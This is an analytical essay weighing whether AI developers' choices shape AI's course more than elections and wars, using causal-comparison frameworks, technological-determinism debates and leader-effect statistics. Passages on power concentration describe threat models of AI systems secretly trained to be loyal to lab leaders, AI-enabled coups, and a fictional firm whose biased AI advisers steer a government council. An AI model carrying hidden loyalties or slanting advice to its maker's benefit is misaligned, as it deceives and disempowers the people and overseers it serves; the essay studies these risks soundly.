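# Do AI developers shape the course of AI more than elections and wars do?

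## What the question asks and how causes can be compared

A small number of people at a few companies decide which of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to build, how fast to build them, and on what terms others may use them. Governments influence AI through laws, spending and trade restrictions. Elections change who governs, and wars change what governments want and what they will fund. Some writers think AI developers' choices will matter more for the long-term future than who wins elections or wars. Others think competition, governments and armed conflict leave developers little room to choose.

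Two decisions illustrate the comparison between developers and elections. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, a language model that almost anyone could download and run. In January 2025 Donald Trump, on the day he returned to the US presidency, revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. It is hard to say which mattered more, because we cannot observe whether another company would soon have published a similar model, or what the order would have achieved if a different president had kept it.

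### Developers, their outlook and the course of AI

AI developers are the founders, executives and senior researchers of companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These companies are usually called laboratories, or labs, even when they employ thousands of people and sell subscriptions. Developers' outlook is what they believe about AI's risks, its benefits and how it should be controlled, and the values they bring to their decisions.

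The course of AI, or its trajectory, has four parts: its pace, who has access to it, what values its systems carry, and who controls its use. One act can affect several of these at once. For example, a lab can release a model with open weights (often loosely called open source), which means that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model, run it and alter it. This widens access, but the lab also gives up most of its control over how the model is used, and others can retrain it to carry different values.

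The answer may differ for different parts of AI's course. Developers might matter most for values, because a lab's staff, rather than voters, choose the training that teaches a model how to behave. Elections may matter more for access and control, because a government can ban chip sales or order a product off the market. Pace depends on money, chips and competition as well as on what people want. These are initial guesses, but they are reason enough to consider each part separately.

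### What would have happened otherwise

Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, first published in December 2022, makes a simple case that developers hold power over AI. It argues that a small group of technologists at a few firms currently decides how to build AI, and will continue to do so unless the wider public gets involved. But someone can have the power to decide without changing the outcome. If any ten executives in the same position, with the same competitors and investors, would have made the same choice, the outcome depends heavily on the position and hardly at all on the outlook of the person who holds it.

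The quantity to look for is the counterfactual difference: how far the outcome differs from what would have happened without the decision or event. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, defines the strength of a cause C in just this way. With E for the size of the effect, it is

E(C and W₁) − E(C₀ and W₀)

where C₀ is a stated alternative to C, and W₁ and W₀ are the background conditions in the two cases, which should match as closely as possible. Anyone who uses the formula has to pick a C₀. For an election the natural choice is a victory for the other side. For a war it might be peace, or the same war with a different winner, and these could give very different answers. For a developer's decision it might be the same person choosing otherwise, or another person in the same post. Only a comparison of different people in the same post bears on outlook.

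Northcott illustrates the point with Sherlock Holmes, who shoots Moriarty dead while Watson stands by with a second revolver, ready to fire if Holmes does not. If Moriarty's death counts as 1 and his survival as 0, Holmes's shot makes all the difference against a baseline in which nobody fires (1 − 0 = 1), but none against one in which Watson fires instead (1 − 1 = 0). Labs have rivals, so the baseline for a lab's decision should usually include what a rival would have done in its place. Replaceability is the chance that someone else would soon have made the same decision or produced the same result. Politicians are replaceable too, since a losing candidate may favour the same rule as the winner.

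Courts have also dealt with replaceable causes. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld (1992) discusses a case in which a railroad carelessly spilled a tank car of gasoline and a man a block away lit a match. His first instinct is to rank the man as the more important cause. He then calls it a close case, because there was a good chance that something else would have ignited the gasoline, and if the match was that easy to replace, the railroad was the more important cause. People who think several labs are racing towards the same systems see any one lab as replaceable, like the match, while people who think a founder's convictions set the direction see the founder as the more important cause, like the gasoline.

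### Significance, persistence and contingency

Persistence, how long an effect lasts before someone reverses it or it washes out, matters as well as size. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, combine the two with replaceability in a formal scheme. They start from some feature of the world and some event that affects it. Let V be the total value that the feature contributes, given the event, and T the time for which it lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the changes that the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then

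significance = ΔV / ΔT

persistence = T

contingency = ΔT / T

and the product of the three is ΔV, the value that the event added or destroyed. Contingency is 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event and 0 if the event makes no difference to how long it lasts. A highly replaceable decision has low contingency.

Their example has four periods, in which a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value. Without the event, the feature is present in periods 2 and 3, and the event adds periods 1 and 4. So persistence is 4, contingency is ½, and significance is 9/2, the average of 1 and 8. The product is 9, the same result as adding 1 and 8. The scheme is useful when nobody can observe ΔV directly but someone can roughly estimate each factor. MacAskill and colleagues think that even quite rough guesses can be informative, since some events differ in value by many orders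 of magnitude.

They don't claim to have the final word, and they sketch a second version in which contingency is a share of the value, ΔV / V, instead of a share of the time. In the example, this raises contingency from 0.5 to 9/15, or 0.6, and changes significance to 15/4, while the product is still 9. A statement such as "this decision was 50% contingent" therefore means little until one knows which definition the speaker is using. They also warn against multiplying expected significance, expected persistence and expected contingency together, because the expectation of a product is not usually the product of the expectations.

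### A worked comparison

The following numbers are invented, and they concern access alone. Suppose that a lab publishes a model's weights and so brings open access to that level of capability forward by 6 months. With probability 0.7, however, a rival would have published something equivalent only 2 months later, so that the lab's decision gained just those 2 months. The expected difference is

0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 months.

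Suppose also that an election brings in a government whose new rule delays access by 12 months. There is a 0.5 chance that the losing side would have issued the same rule, and a 0.4 chance that the courts strike it down before it has any effect, whoever issues it. The expected difference is

12 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3.6 months.

The same calculations fit the terms MacAskill and colleagues use. Here, persistence is the expected number of months of early access or delay if the event happens. Contingency is the fraction of those months that would not have occurred without the event.

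| | Visible effect | Persistence | Contingency | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | 6 months earlier | 6.0 months | 0.53 | 3.2 months |
| Election and rule | 12 months later | 7.2 months | 0.50 | 3.6 months |

The election's visible effect is twice as large as the release's, but its expected difference is only an eighth larger. That lead depends on the estimated chance of a rival release, and nobody knows such probabilities to within a tenth. If the chance is 0.6, the two expected differences are equal, and below 0.6 the release's is larger.

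The table also doesn't show how much each effect matters. A month of early access to a model that summarises emails matters less than a month with one that can help to design a pathogen, and people disagree about whether earlier access is good. We can compare the size of two effects in months without settling that disagreement, but we would have to settle it to compare their value.

### Causes that multiply

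So far the release and the rule have each acted alone. In practice, each changes what the other can do, which makes it hard to give developers, say, 60% of the credit and governments 40%. According to Francis and Kaufer's *Beyond Nature vs. Nurture*, a journalist once asked the psychologist Donald Hebb whether genes or environment mattered more to personality, and Hebb compared this to asking whether length or width contributes more to the area of a rectangle.

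In another invented example about access, the number of people who use an open model is the number the lab's release could reach, multiplied by the share the law allows to use it. At first the release could reach 10 million people and the law allows 20% of them to use it, which makes 2 million users. Then the lab doubles its reach to 20 million and the government doubles the permitted share to 40%, which makes 8 million users. How much of the extra 6 million each of them added depends on which change one counts first, and no fact about the case favours either order. If one counts the lab's change first, the lab added 2 million and the government 4 million. If one counts the government's change first, the figures are reversed.

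Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, argues that only causes that act independently of one another have shares in a single event. If two men each lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting bricks, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Forces in physics do act independently, which is why in classical physics it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, as Sober (2010) notes in *Apportioning causal responsibility*.

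It seems possible to rank necessary causes, though some lawyers and historians conclude that nobody can. Strassfeld cites a remark that if the fall of Rome took both malarial mosquitoes and the spread of Christianity, the mosquitoes were as necessary as the Christians. He thinks that refusing to rank such causes goes too far, since it would stop anyone from saying that Lenin mattered more than Stalin to the success of the Bolshevik Revolution. We can compare the two men by asking how different things would have been without each of them. The two answers need not add up to 100%, and generally won't when causes multiply.

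A cause is not more important than another just because it set the other in motion. The legal scholar Aaron Gershonowitz proposed roughly the opposite, that the initiating cause should get the credit, and Strassfeld replies with the example of the Treaty of Versailles. Hitler would not have come to power without the treaty, but few historians call it a more important cause of the Second World War than Hitler. Similarly, a government whose chip policy prompts a lab to publish its model's weights is not for that reason the main cause of the result, and neither is a lab whose product prompts a law.

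### Three meanings of "more"

Saying that developers shape AI "more" can mean that they account for more of the differences among many models, countries or years. This kind of comparison makes sense even for rectangles. In Macmillan's *A geometric analogy to heritability*, a textbook illustration, a group of rectangles differ in area because they differ in length. Northcott imagines a field with three strains of corn and three fertilisers. Changing the strain moves the average height by at most 10 cm, and changing the fertiliser moves it by up to 60 cm. The usual statistical technique, analysis of variance, squares each average's deviation from the overall mean, adds up the squares for each factor and multiplies each sum by 3, because the field has three strains and three fertilisers. That gives 3 × 50 = 150 for the strains and 3 × 1,800 = 5,400 for the fertilisers, so fertiliser accounts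 for 97% of the variation.

With other strains and three nearly identical fertilisers, the ranking could reverse, which is why Lewontin calls the analysis local. The problem would be severe for AI. A study of American labs in a single year would find that elections explain none of the differences among them, because every lab had the same president. A study of one lab across several presidencies might find the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* adds that the effect of an environment may depend on the genes, and that certain genes may be more common in certain environments. Both complications probably have counterparts in AI. A founder's outlook may matter most where the law is loose, and founders who dislike regulation may settle where there is little of it.

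The share of variation a cause accounts for, even when large, is also a poor guide to what an intervention could do. Lewontin points out that genes may account for all the variation in a trait even though a simple change of environment would transform it. Likewise, developers could account for nearly every present difference between AI systems, and a new law could still change all those systems at once.

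"More" can instead mean a larger effect per decision, as estimated in the worked comparison. This meaning is the useful one for someone choosing where to spend effort, but it doesn't measure the total effect of all decisions. American voters choose a president every four years, while labs decide on releases, budgets and training methods many times a year. An election could have a larger effect than any single release but a smaller one than all the releases before the next election combined.

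Finally, "more" can mean more lasting. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers the common objection that the effects of present actions fade before the far future. He looks for effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. The extreme case is lock-in, in which an arrangement or a set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. MacAskill prefers a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which the long-run state of some feature of the world is uncertain before a certain moment and far fewer possibilities remain after it. He concedes that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and milder forms of dependence on the past.

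Lock-in can begin with temporary power. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, and uses the 20 to secure 40. If something like that is possible, a decision that shifts access by three months could be trivial, or could matter enormously because it helped settle who held power when the process began. MacAskill is not confident that such events will occur, and his reasoning does not necessarily make developers the more important cause. One of his examples is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. That is a contest between states, though an AI lab might well provide the means of winning it.

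## The theoretical argument that developers' choices dominate, and its critics

A lab that built the first superintelligence would not necessarily decide what anyone did with it. For developers' choices to matter more than elections and wars, four things have to be true:

1. Few people decide how companies build the most capable AI.
2. Competition does not force their choices.
3. The results last.
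4. Governments will not, or cannot, override them.

Different writers defend different parts of this argument, and an opponent needs to refute only one premise. If each of the four premises had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. They probably aren't independent, though, because a single event could make several of them true. For example, a lab that pulled far ahead of its rivals would face less competition and have more means of resisting a government.

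Some people who expect superintelligence soon hold an extreme version of the argument. They think almost everything about the future depends on whether someone works out how to build a superintelligence before anyone works out how to build one that does what people want. They think the heads of the leading labs are mistaken rather than malicious, so the task is to explain the mistake to them. This view gives developers' outlook about as much weight as it could have. But its holders admit that getting a hearing with the head of a lab depends on economics and politics. The opposite extreme is the view that only politics can settle the matter, because a lab whose leaders changed their minds would lose its place to another.

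### Few people decide

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, begins with the observation that power is still fairly spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. AI could change this by doing the work that people now do, which would shift income from workers to the owners of machines. Small groups could also take on projects that now need huge workforces. Amazon needs 1.5 million people, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Somebody had to convince those people that the work was at least acceptable. AI workers would need no convincing, unless their developers had trained them to refuse some kinds of work.

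The most important step in the argument is that the first lab to automate AI research might set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. If that lab starts far enough ahead, or gains enough at the beginning, its rivals might never catch up. Meanwhile, AI would be replacing the lab's own employees, leaving fewer people to direct more work.

80,000 Hours also lists ways in which this could fail to happen. The feedback from automated research might be weak, so that companies that are behind catch up. Progress might come to depend less on expensive initial training and more on the computation a model uses to answer each question, which would let more companies compete. If competition stays strong, companies will keep selling their best models to the public, and ordinary users will become more capable too.

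Only a few people now make the main decisions at the leading labs, clearly enough that this is hard to dispute. Whether a few people will make the important decisions for everyone else is much less certain, because that depends on a feedback loop whose strength nobody knows. The number of labs also matters. Five chief executives are a small group, but each has to consider what the other four will do.

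### Whether competition fixes the path

If technology follows a path that nobody chooses, it hardly matters how few people are in charge. The economist Heilbroner (1967) argued in *Do Machines Make History?* that there is such a path, at least for production technology in societies that want to develop it. He thought the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, hydroelectric power after the steam-mill, and nuclear power after electricity.

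He offered three kinds of evidence. First, inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier. Second, technology rarely leaps ahead. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, technology seems predictable in outline, since many scientists would be willing to say roughly what it will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

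People can't apply knowledge they don't have or build what their industry can't make, and these two constraints could explain the pattern. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton needed iron cylinders accurate enough to fit a piston, and had trouble getting them even in the eighteenth century. For a steam engine to be useful, many other industries also had to adapt to it, which took specialised trades and a large stock of capital.

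Heilbroner did not call this proof, and his evidence better supports the weaker conclusion that some inventions have prerequisites. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500, for example. But technology can have prerequisites and still develop along many paths, and knowing the prerequisites is little help in predicting which path people will take. Simultaneous discovery is the evidence most relevant to AI developers, because it makes any one inventor replaceable. But labs also decide whom to sell to and how a model should behave, and the history of inventions is weaker evidence about whether someone else would have made the same decisions.

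Heilbroner allowed for such choices. French and English manufacturers both tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not catch on in either country because there was too little government interest or demand. It succeeded in America mainly because the government supported it, but also because labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He concluded that the general level of technology may follow its own sequence while society influences where people apply it. He was also cautious about linking technology to politics, because the Soviet Union and the United States had opposite political systems even though they used similar industrial technology, which gave both of them managers and technicians.

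Computing power constrains AI much as cylinders constrained Watt. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made this point in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers understood the basic method for training neural networks long before it had much effect, because computation cost too much. Once computation is cheap, any doctoral student can experiment, so the breakthrough is unlikely to come long after that. On this account, a brilliant researcher can change when a discovery happens, but only within a period determined by the price of computation.

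Dafoe separates several claims that go by the name "determinism". Some concern design. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters, so their planners were using streets for a political purpose. On this view, designers have more influence, and a developer who decides which requests a model will refuse has the same sort of influence. Another claim, which Dafoe takes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is that unintended consequences keep changing the course of history, so neither structure nor choice explains much of it. Other scholars point to long-run trends that no individual seems to control, such as the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip.

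A scholar's method often predicts which side they will take. People who study the daily work of inventors tend to find that ideas, personalities and accidents mattered, while people who study centuries tend to find regular patterns. Dafoe compares this to a science of waves in which some researchers show that wind makes ripples, others show that thrown rocks make waves, and an eccentric reports that the water level everywhere follows the Moon. The others would be wrong to dismiss the eccentric merely because nobody has explained how the Moon moves water. Both kinds of finding can be true at their own scale, so an account of one heated meeting at a lab can't refute a claim about decades, and a smooth trend can't rule out that the meeting affected what the lab released.

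Dafoe's own explanation for the patterns is military-economic adaptationism. He agrees with opponents of determinism that technology only opens a door, but adds that competition "forces us through". Any group may ignore a useful technology, but if another group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Competition can have this effect even when it isn't visible, because people anticipate it. Governments and companies change course before a rival defeats them, just as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the aeroplane to crash.

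His main example is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan went without much of Western technology for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could from the West.

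Japan's case fits the theory, but it also shows how long competition can take to arrive. Two centuries would be long enough for people to live by their own choices. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan had this freedom because it was an island. Few labs are so well protected, since their rivals can recruit the same researchers and sell to the same customers. How much competition limits a lab's choices therefore depends on how long the lab could depart from the profitable course before losing ground to a rival.

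Some statistical evidence supports the idea that rivalry speeds up technology. *Technological Change and the International System* follows twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, over almost 200 years to explain why many countries sometimes adopt many technologies faster at the same time. According to PoliSciData, a site that summarises political research, the study finds that adoption is faster when power is spread among more countries and they compete more. Changes in the distribution of power also come before changes in the rate of adoption, as one would expect if rivalry were the cause. But these findings concern only the pace of adoption, and don't show whether different versions of the technologies could have won.

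Social constructivists, who study how society shapes technology, say that technologies often could have developed differently. They study the competing designs and dead ends that later accounts leave out. Early makers of bicycles had different ideas of what a bicycle was for, and nothing guaranteed that the modern design would win. Constructivists also suspect that people who call a technology inevitable are excusing themselves. The Cosmos Institute accuses Mechanize of this. Mechanize wants AI to automate all work, and its founders wrote that "We do not control our technological trajectory". The institute replies that people have steered technology before, and it wants an AI equivalent of renewable energy. Dafoe is less hopeful. He thinks that people often exaggerate how much early investment in alternatives such as wind power or electric cars would have changed the outcome.

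The historian Thomas Hughes takes a position between these two. He argued that people can shape a technical system fairly easily while it is young, but that it gains "technological momentum" and becomes harder to redirect as they invest money and skills in it. American cities that spread out to suit cars, for example, can't easily become cities for pedestrians. If this is right, the same decision by a developer matters more early than late. But momentum has limits. Hughes also described how Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its tradition of local government, until they became too expensive and the country turned to a national grid.

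Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, argues in *No True Scotland* that determinists dismiss too much history. Premodern societies differed widely in their technology. Polynesian sailors made navigational charts out of sticks, and Cahokia, in North America, became a large and powerful society without writing. The surviving record probably understates this variety. In the second century, for example, the Kushan built wooden towers of 400 to 700 feet near modern Peshawar, taller than almost anything in Rome at the time, but lightning eventually burned them down.

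A determinist can answer that such societies don't count because they never had an industrial revolution. In a later essay Heilbroner wrote that capitalism acts as an "economic force field", which makes technical change more orderly than it was in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that historians still disagree about what made the industrial revolution possible. Mining technology mattered most if it was coal, but the printing press did if it was the exchange of ideas. Until historians settle this, nobody can say which earlier inventions were on the main path.

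Maas is right that we shouldn't dismiss these cases. They show that societies could get by with very different technologies, which is evidence against a single path of technological development. They are weaker evidence about AI labs, which compete with each other far more directly than Polynesia and Rome did, and Maas grants that recent and similar societies may teach us more. His separate collection of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology is more relevant, although he says that many of them need much more analysis. Even a complete list would not tell us how often restraint works, because we would also need to count the attempts that failed.

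Competition seems to limit some parts of AI's course more than others. A lab that stops improving its models will lose customers and staff, so its leaders have little control over the overall pace of progress unless they are far ahead. They have more freedom where several choices sell about equally well, as may be true of many decisions about a model's values. Dafoe seems to have acted on a similar belief. He left a research centre he had founded and went to advise the heads of DeepMind, because he thinks the ideas and character of a few individuals matter a great deal at pivotal moments. He praises the heads of DeepMind highly, and they employ him, so his testimony on this point should be given somewhat less weight.

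### How long the results could last

Most of a lab's decisions don't last long, because new models soon replace old ones and the lab can change its rules. The argument that developers' choices dominate depends on some decisions lasting much longer. In the Forethought essay on persistence, MacAskill describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might make that possible.

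MacAskill's main example is a constitution that AGI enforces. Whoever holds supreme power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. They make the military and police robots obey the AGI, and store copies of it in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. The AGI's goals might drift as it learns, so they can reload the original from time to time and have it check the current version. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, if each could inspect the other's AI well enough to confirm what it was loyal to.

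Death has so far limited how long any ruler's values could last, and AGI might remove that limit. MacAskill asks us to imagine that Stalin in the 1950s had an AI that closely imitated his personality, and put copies of it in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. A ruler who was content to die could get a similar result by designing his successors. Most future beings will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose their preferences. A dictator could have subjects designed never to want to rebel, so he wouldn't need to spy on them. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religion or politics.

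Other developments could remove what used to upset settled arrangements. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, new technology will no longer overturn the existing order. A single world power would have no foreign enemies. If several powers remained, defence might become so much easier than attack that everybody kept what they had. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space. The Sun gives out enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, so whoever was strongest or richest when settlement began might hold most of those systems indefinitely.

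The natural objection is that history has always been in flux. MacAskill responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the ball's path during the spin but the ball always comes to rest. The comparison shows that past flux doesn't guarantee future flux, but not that history is slowing down. For that claim he relies on the mechanisms he proposes, nearly all of which require AGI. In August 2025 he cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, on one definition of AGI.

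People who expect the effects of present actions to fade usually make an exception for human extinction, but MacAskill doubts that extinction is so different. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50%. If both chances were 50%, the probability that our part of the universe would stay empty would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and whether that is worth much depends on whether humans would do better than their replacements. Anyone willing to judge that has little principled reason to refuse to judge whether one human government would do better than another.

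He expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly the spread between the best and worst ways it might go, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives no calculation for this personal estimate.

The supreme power that has AGI enforce its constitution could be a country or a company. MacAskill also suggests that America's founders might have an extremely lasting effect if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds its constitutional values into AI. Politicians of the 1780s would then have helped decide what the AI enforced.

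Developers do have a special role in the design of minds, because they already choose how to train AI systems. But their values will persist through those systems only if training reliably produces the values they intend, and whether it can is still an open technical question. If it can't, a lab's decision to build a system could have permanent effects even though its leaders' values had none.

### Whether governments can override a lab

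In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the country running, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. Today coups almost never happen in mature democracies, let alone succeed. But 80,000 Hours argues that AI could make the cooperation of soldiers and officials unnecessary. A small group with a large AI workforce might be able to carry out a coup without help from anyone else.

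Someone could use AI to seize power in several ways. A government might train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. A lab's leaders might secretly make their systems loyal to themselves, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to later ones they helped build, including some the army would buy. A company or country with a strong lead in hacking could take over or disable many military systems at once. The force could be small, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Of these routes, only secret loyalty particularly favors labs, because they train the systems. AI that obeys the president personally would favor whoever won the last election.

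Even without a coup, a company might become too important to control. Governments look after their citizens partly because healthy, contented people work, pay taxes and don't rebel. If machines did the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Countries might still hold elections, but if AI advanced fast enough, a lot would change between them. People who relied on AI for advice might also get answers that favoured the company that built it.

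Critics usually reply that companies depend on states. A lab's data centres are in some country's territory and need a great deal of electricity. Its chips cross borders, courts enforce its contracts, and the police can arrest its directors. Having the best model does not by itself free a company from this dependence. 80,000 Hours adds that people who have power today, including voters and the media, will try hard to keep it if they can tell what is happening. If AI doesn't reliably pursue the goals its makers want, anyone planning to use it for a coup also has to worry that it will act against them.

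An invented scenario in the same profile shows how the reply could fail even if a company defies no one. A firm called Apex automates AI research in 2029, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict that doing so will collapse the economy and let China overtake the United States, and the attempt fails. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

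This story is fictional, and it assumes that nobody finds the bias in Apex's systems and that the other six members let one supplier advise them on everything. It is still useful for thinking about timing, because its government is strong enough to take over the whole industry at the beginning and then gradually loses its power. If real governments followed that pattern, developers would end up in control partly because politicians had failed to act while they could. A different election result might have changed that, in which case the election would also have made a large difference.

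So the claim that governments will not stop a lab is quite different from the claim that they cannot. A government that could stop a lab and chooses not to has made a political decision, which voters may be able to change. The argument for developers is strongest if governments can't act, and that depends on AI much more powerful than a company needs to grow rich. Attempts to prevent a takeover by a company could also backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of labs may make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

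### Competition and voters

The argument that competition leaves developers little influence applies to elections too. People who make this argument often say that a cautious lab would only lose its place to a reckless one. If voters elect a government that slows AI down and a rival state carries on, their country faces the same pressure that Dafoe describes. Anyone who uses competition to show that developers don't matter has to explain why elections still would. The argument also applies to wars if any other path for AI would eventually have lost out whoever won, though military rivalry itself would then be one of the main forces shaping AI.

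Anyone who thinks labs have real freedom faces the reverse problem. If competition is weak enough for a founder's convictions to change the result, it may also be weak enough for a law to change it. A lab could have freedom that its government lacks, for instance if it was years ahead of other companies while its country was at war. In general, though, the stronger the competition, the less both developers and voters can decide.

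Governments, however, can change the competition itself by binding every company in a country to the same law and by making agreements with other governments. A lab can call for such rules but can't impose them on its rivals. Dafoe argues that if the world could coordinate, even a partial solution to the problem of making AI do what people intend might be enough, since people could use AI only where it was safe. Without coordination, he argues, a full solution might still leave great powers using obedient AI against one another.

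Believing that a technology is inevitable can make people less likely to try to change its course. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long seen technological determinism as antidemocratic, and asks how people come to believe that some technologies are unavoidable. Voters who believe this have no reason to demand a say. Dafoe warns, conversely, that people who misjudge what they can change will waste effort on what they can't.

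He applies this to his own field. Researchers worried about the dangers of AGI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. Their outlook clearly influenced what they worked on, but companies also needed the method to make products people would buy, and Dafoe guesses that without those researchers it might have arrived two years later. He expects more lasting effects from work the market won't reward in time, such as finding out whether a system is deceiving its makers. A company can sell a model for years without solving that problem, so whether anyone solves it before it becomes dangerous may depend much more on what developers believe or what governments require.

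Heilbroner thought technology's power over society was specific to a period when technical change had sped up but the institutions for controlling it were still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On that view, competition is as strong as it is today partly because governments have not yet built those institutions.

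## Statistical studies of whether individual leaders matter

Economists and political scientists have tried to measure how much individual leaders matter by comparing different people in the same post. This is the relevant comparison for judging whether a leader's outlook matters. AI labs are too few and too new for it, so the evidence comes from countries, cities, companies, sports teams and scientific fields.

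### Leaders who died in office

China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death. Mao's forced collectivisation makes it plausible that the change of leader explains the difference, but comparing growth under successive leaders is generally a poor way to measure their effect, because growth also affects who holds power. American presidents are more likely to win re-election in a boom, and coups are rarer where the economy is growing fast. A leader who loses power during a recession will look worse than a successor who takes office just before the recovery, even if neither affected growth.

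Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths is close to random and doesn't depend on the state of the economy. This makes each death a natural experiment, an unplanned event that researchers can use to separate cause from coincidence. Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, 28 were assassinated, and Jones and Olken excluded them because an assassin may be reacting to the state of the country. That left 77 deaths, 57 of them with usable growth data. Heart disease was the most common cause, but some deaths were accidents, such as that of Harold Holt of Australia, who drowned while skin-diving.

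For each death they compared average growth in income per person over the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. They were not asking whether growth went up or down. A country that loses a good leader should do worse and one that loses a bad leader should do better, and the average change across the 57 deaths was almost exactly zero. If leaders matter, the changes should be unusually large in both directions. So Jones and Olken squared each change and divided it by the squared change that the country's ordinary ups and downs would produce:

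J = (1/Z) × Σ (POSTᵢ − PREᵢ)² / (2σᵢ² / T)

Here Z is the number of deaths, PREᵢ and POSTᵢ are the two growth averages, T is the number of years in each average, and σᵢ² is the normal variance of yearly growth in that country. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1.

J was 1.312, so the variance of the change in growth was 31% greater than normal. Most of the change after a leader's death is still due to chance. Suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation (a measure of spread, the square root of the variance) of 6 percentage points, about the average for these countries. Chance alone would then give the difference between two five-year averages a standard deviation of √(2 × 6² / 5), or 3.8 points. Raising the variance by 31% increases this to about 4.3 points.

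Leaders nevertheless have a large economic effect. If successive leaders are no more alike than two leaders chosen at random, the extra spread implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. After ten years, the country would be roughly 16% richer than under an average leader.

The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. Chance would produce a J this high about 6% of the time. A second test, which uses only each change's rank among the changes in the same country's other years, put the figure below 2%. Both results became stronger when Jones and Olken dropped the ten leaders who had served less than two years. When they pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths caused it.

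Nearly all of the effect came from autocracies. J was 1.621 for the 29 autocrats and 1.000 for the 22 leaders of democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in the nine cases without political parties, but Jones and Olken could not detect it in the fifteen with parties. It was also stronger where there was no legislature. Jones and Olken see this as support for the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that individuals could matter a great deal if neither a bureaucracy nor custom constrained them.

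The poorest countries are an exception. They showed no effect, although 11 of the 15 leaders who died there were autocrats. Jones and Olken suggest that a leader can't do much with a state that barely functions. If so, to have an effect a leader needs both the freedom to give orders and an organisation that can carry them out, and a well-funded AI lab is certainly such an organisation.

The result for democracies is weaker evidence about elections than it might seem. When a leader dies, the successor often comes from the same party, as Harry Truman did after Franklin Roosevelt, whereas an election can give power to an opposing party. Twenty-two deaths are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

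### Assassins who missed

Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders' natural deaths, but wars are rare enough that they could easily have missed one. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), they compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, using data from 1875 to 2004. They chose this comparison because assassins tend to strike in troubled times, which would make a comparison with countries at peace misleading, whereas whether an attempt succeeds is largely a matter of luck.

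Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Part of this gap may arise because a leader who survives an attempt has a reason to crack down. Killing a leader tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, while there was weaker evidence that it helped to end large ones.

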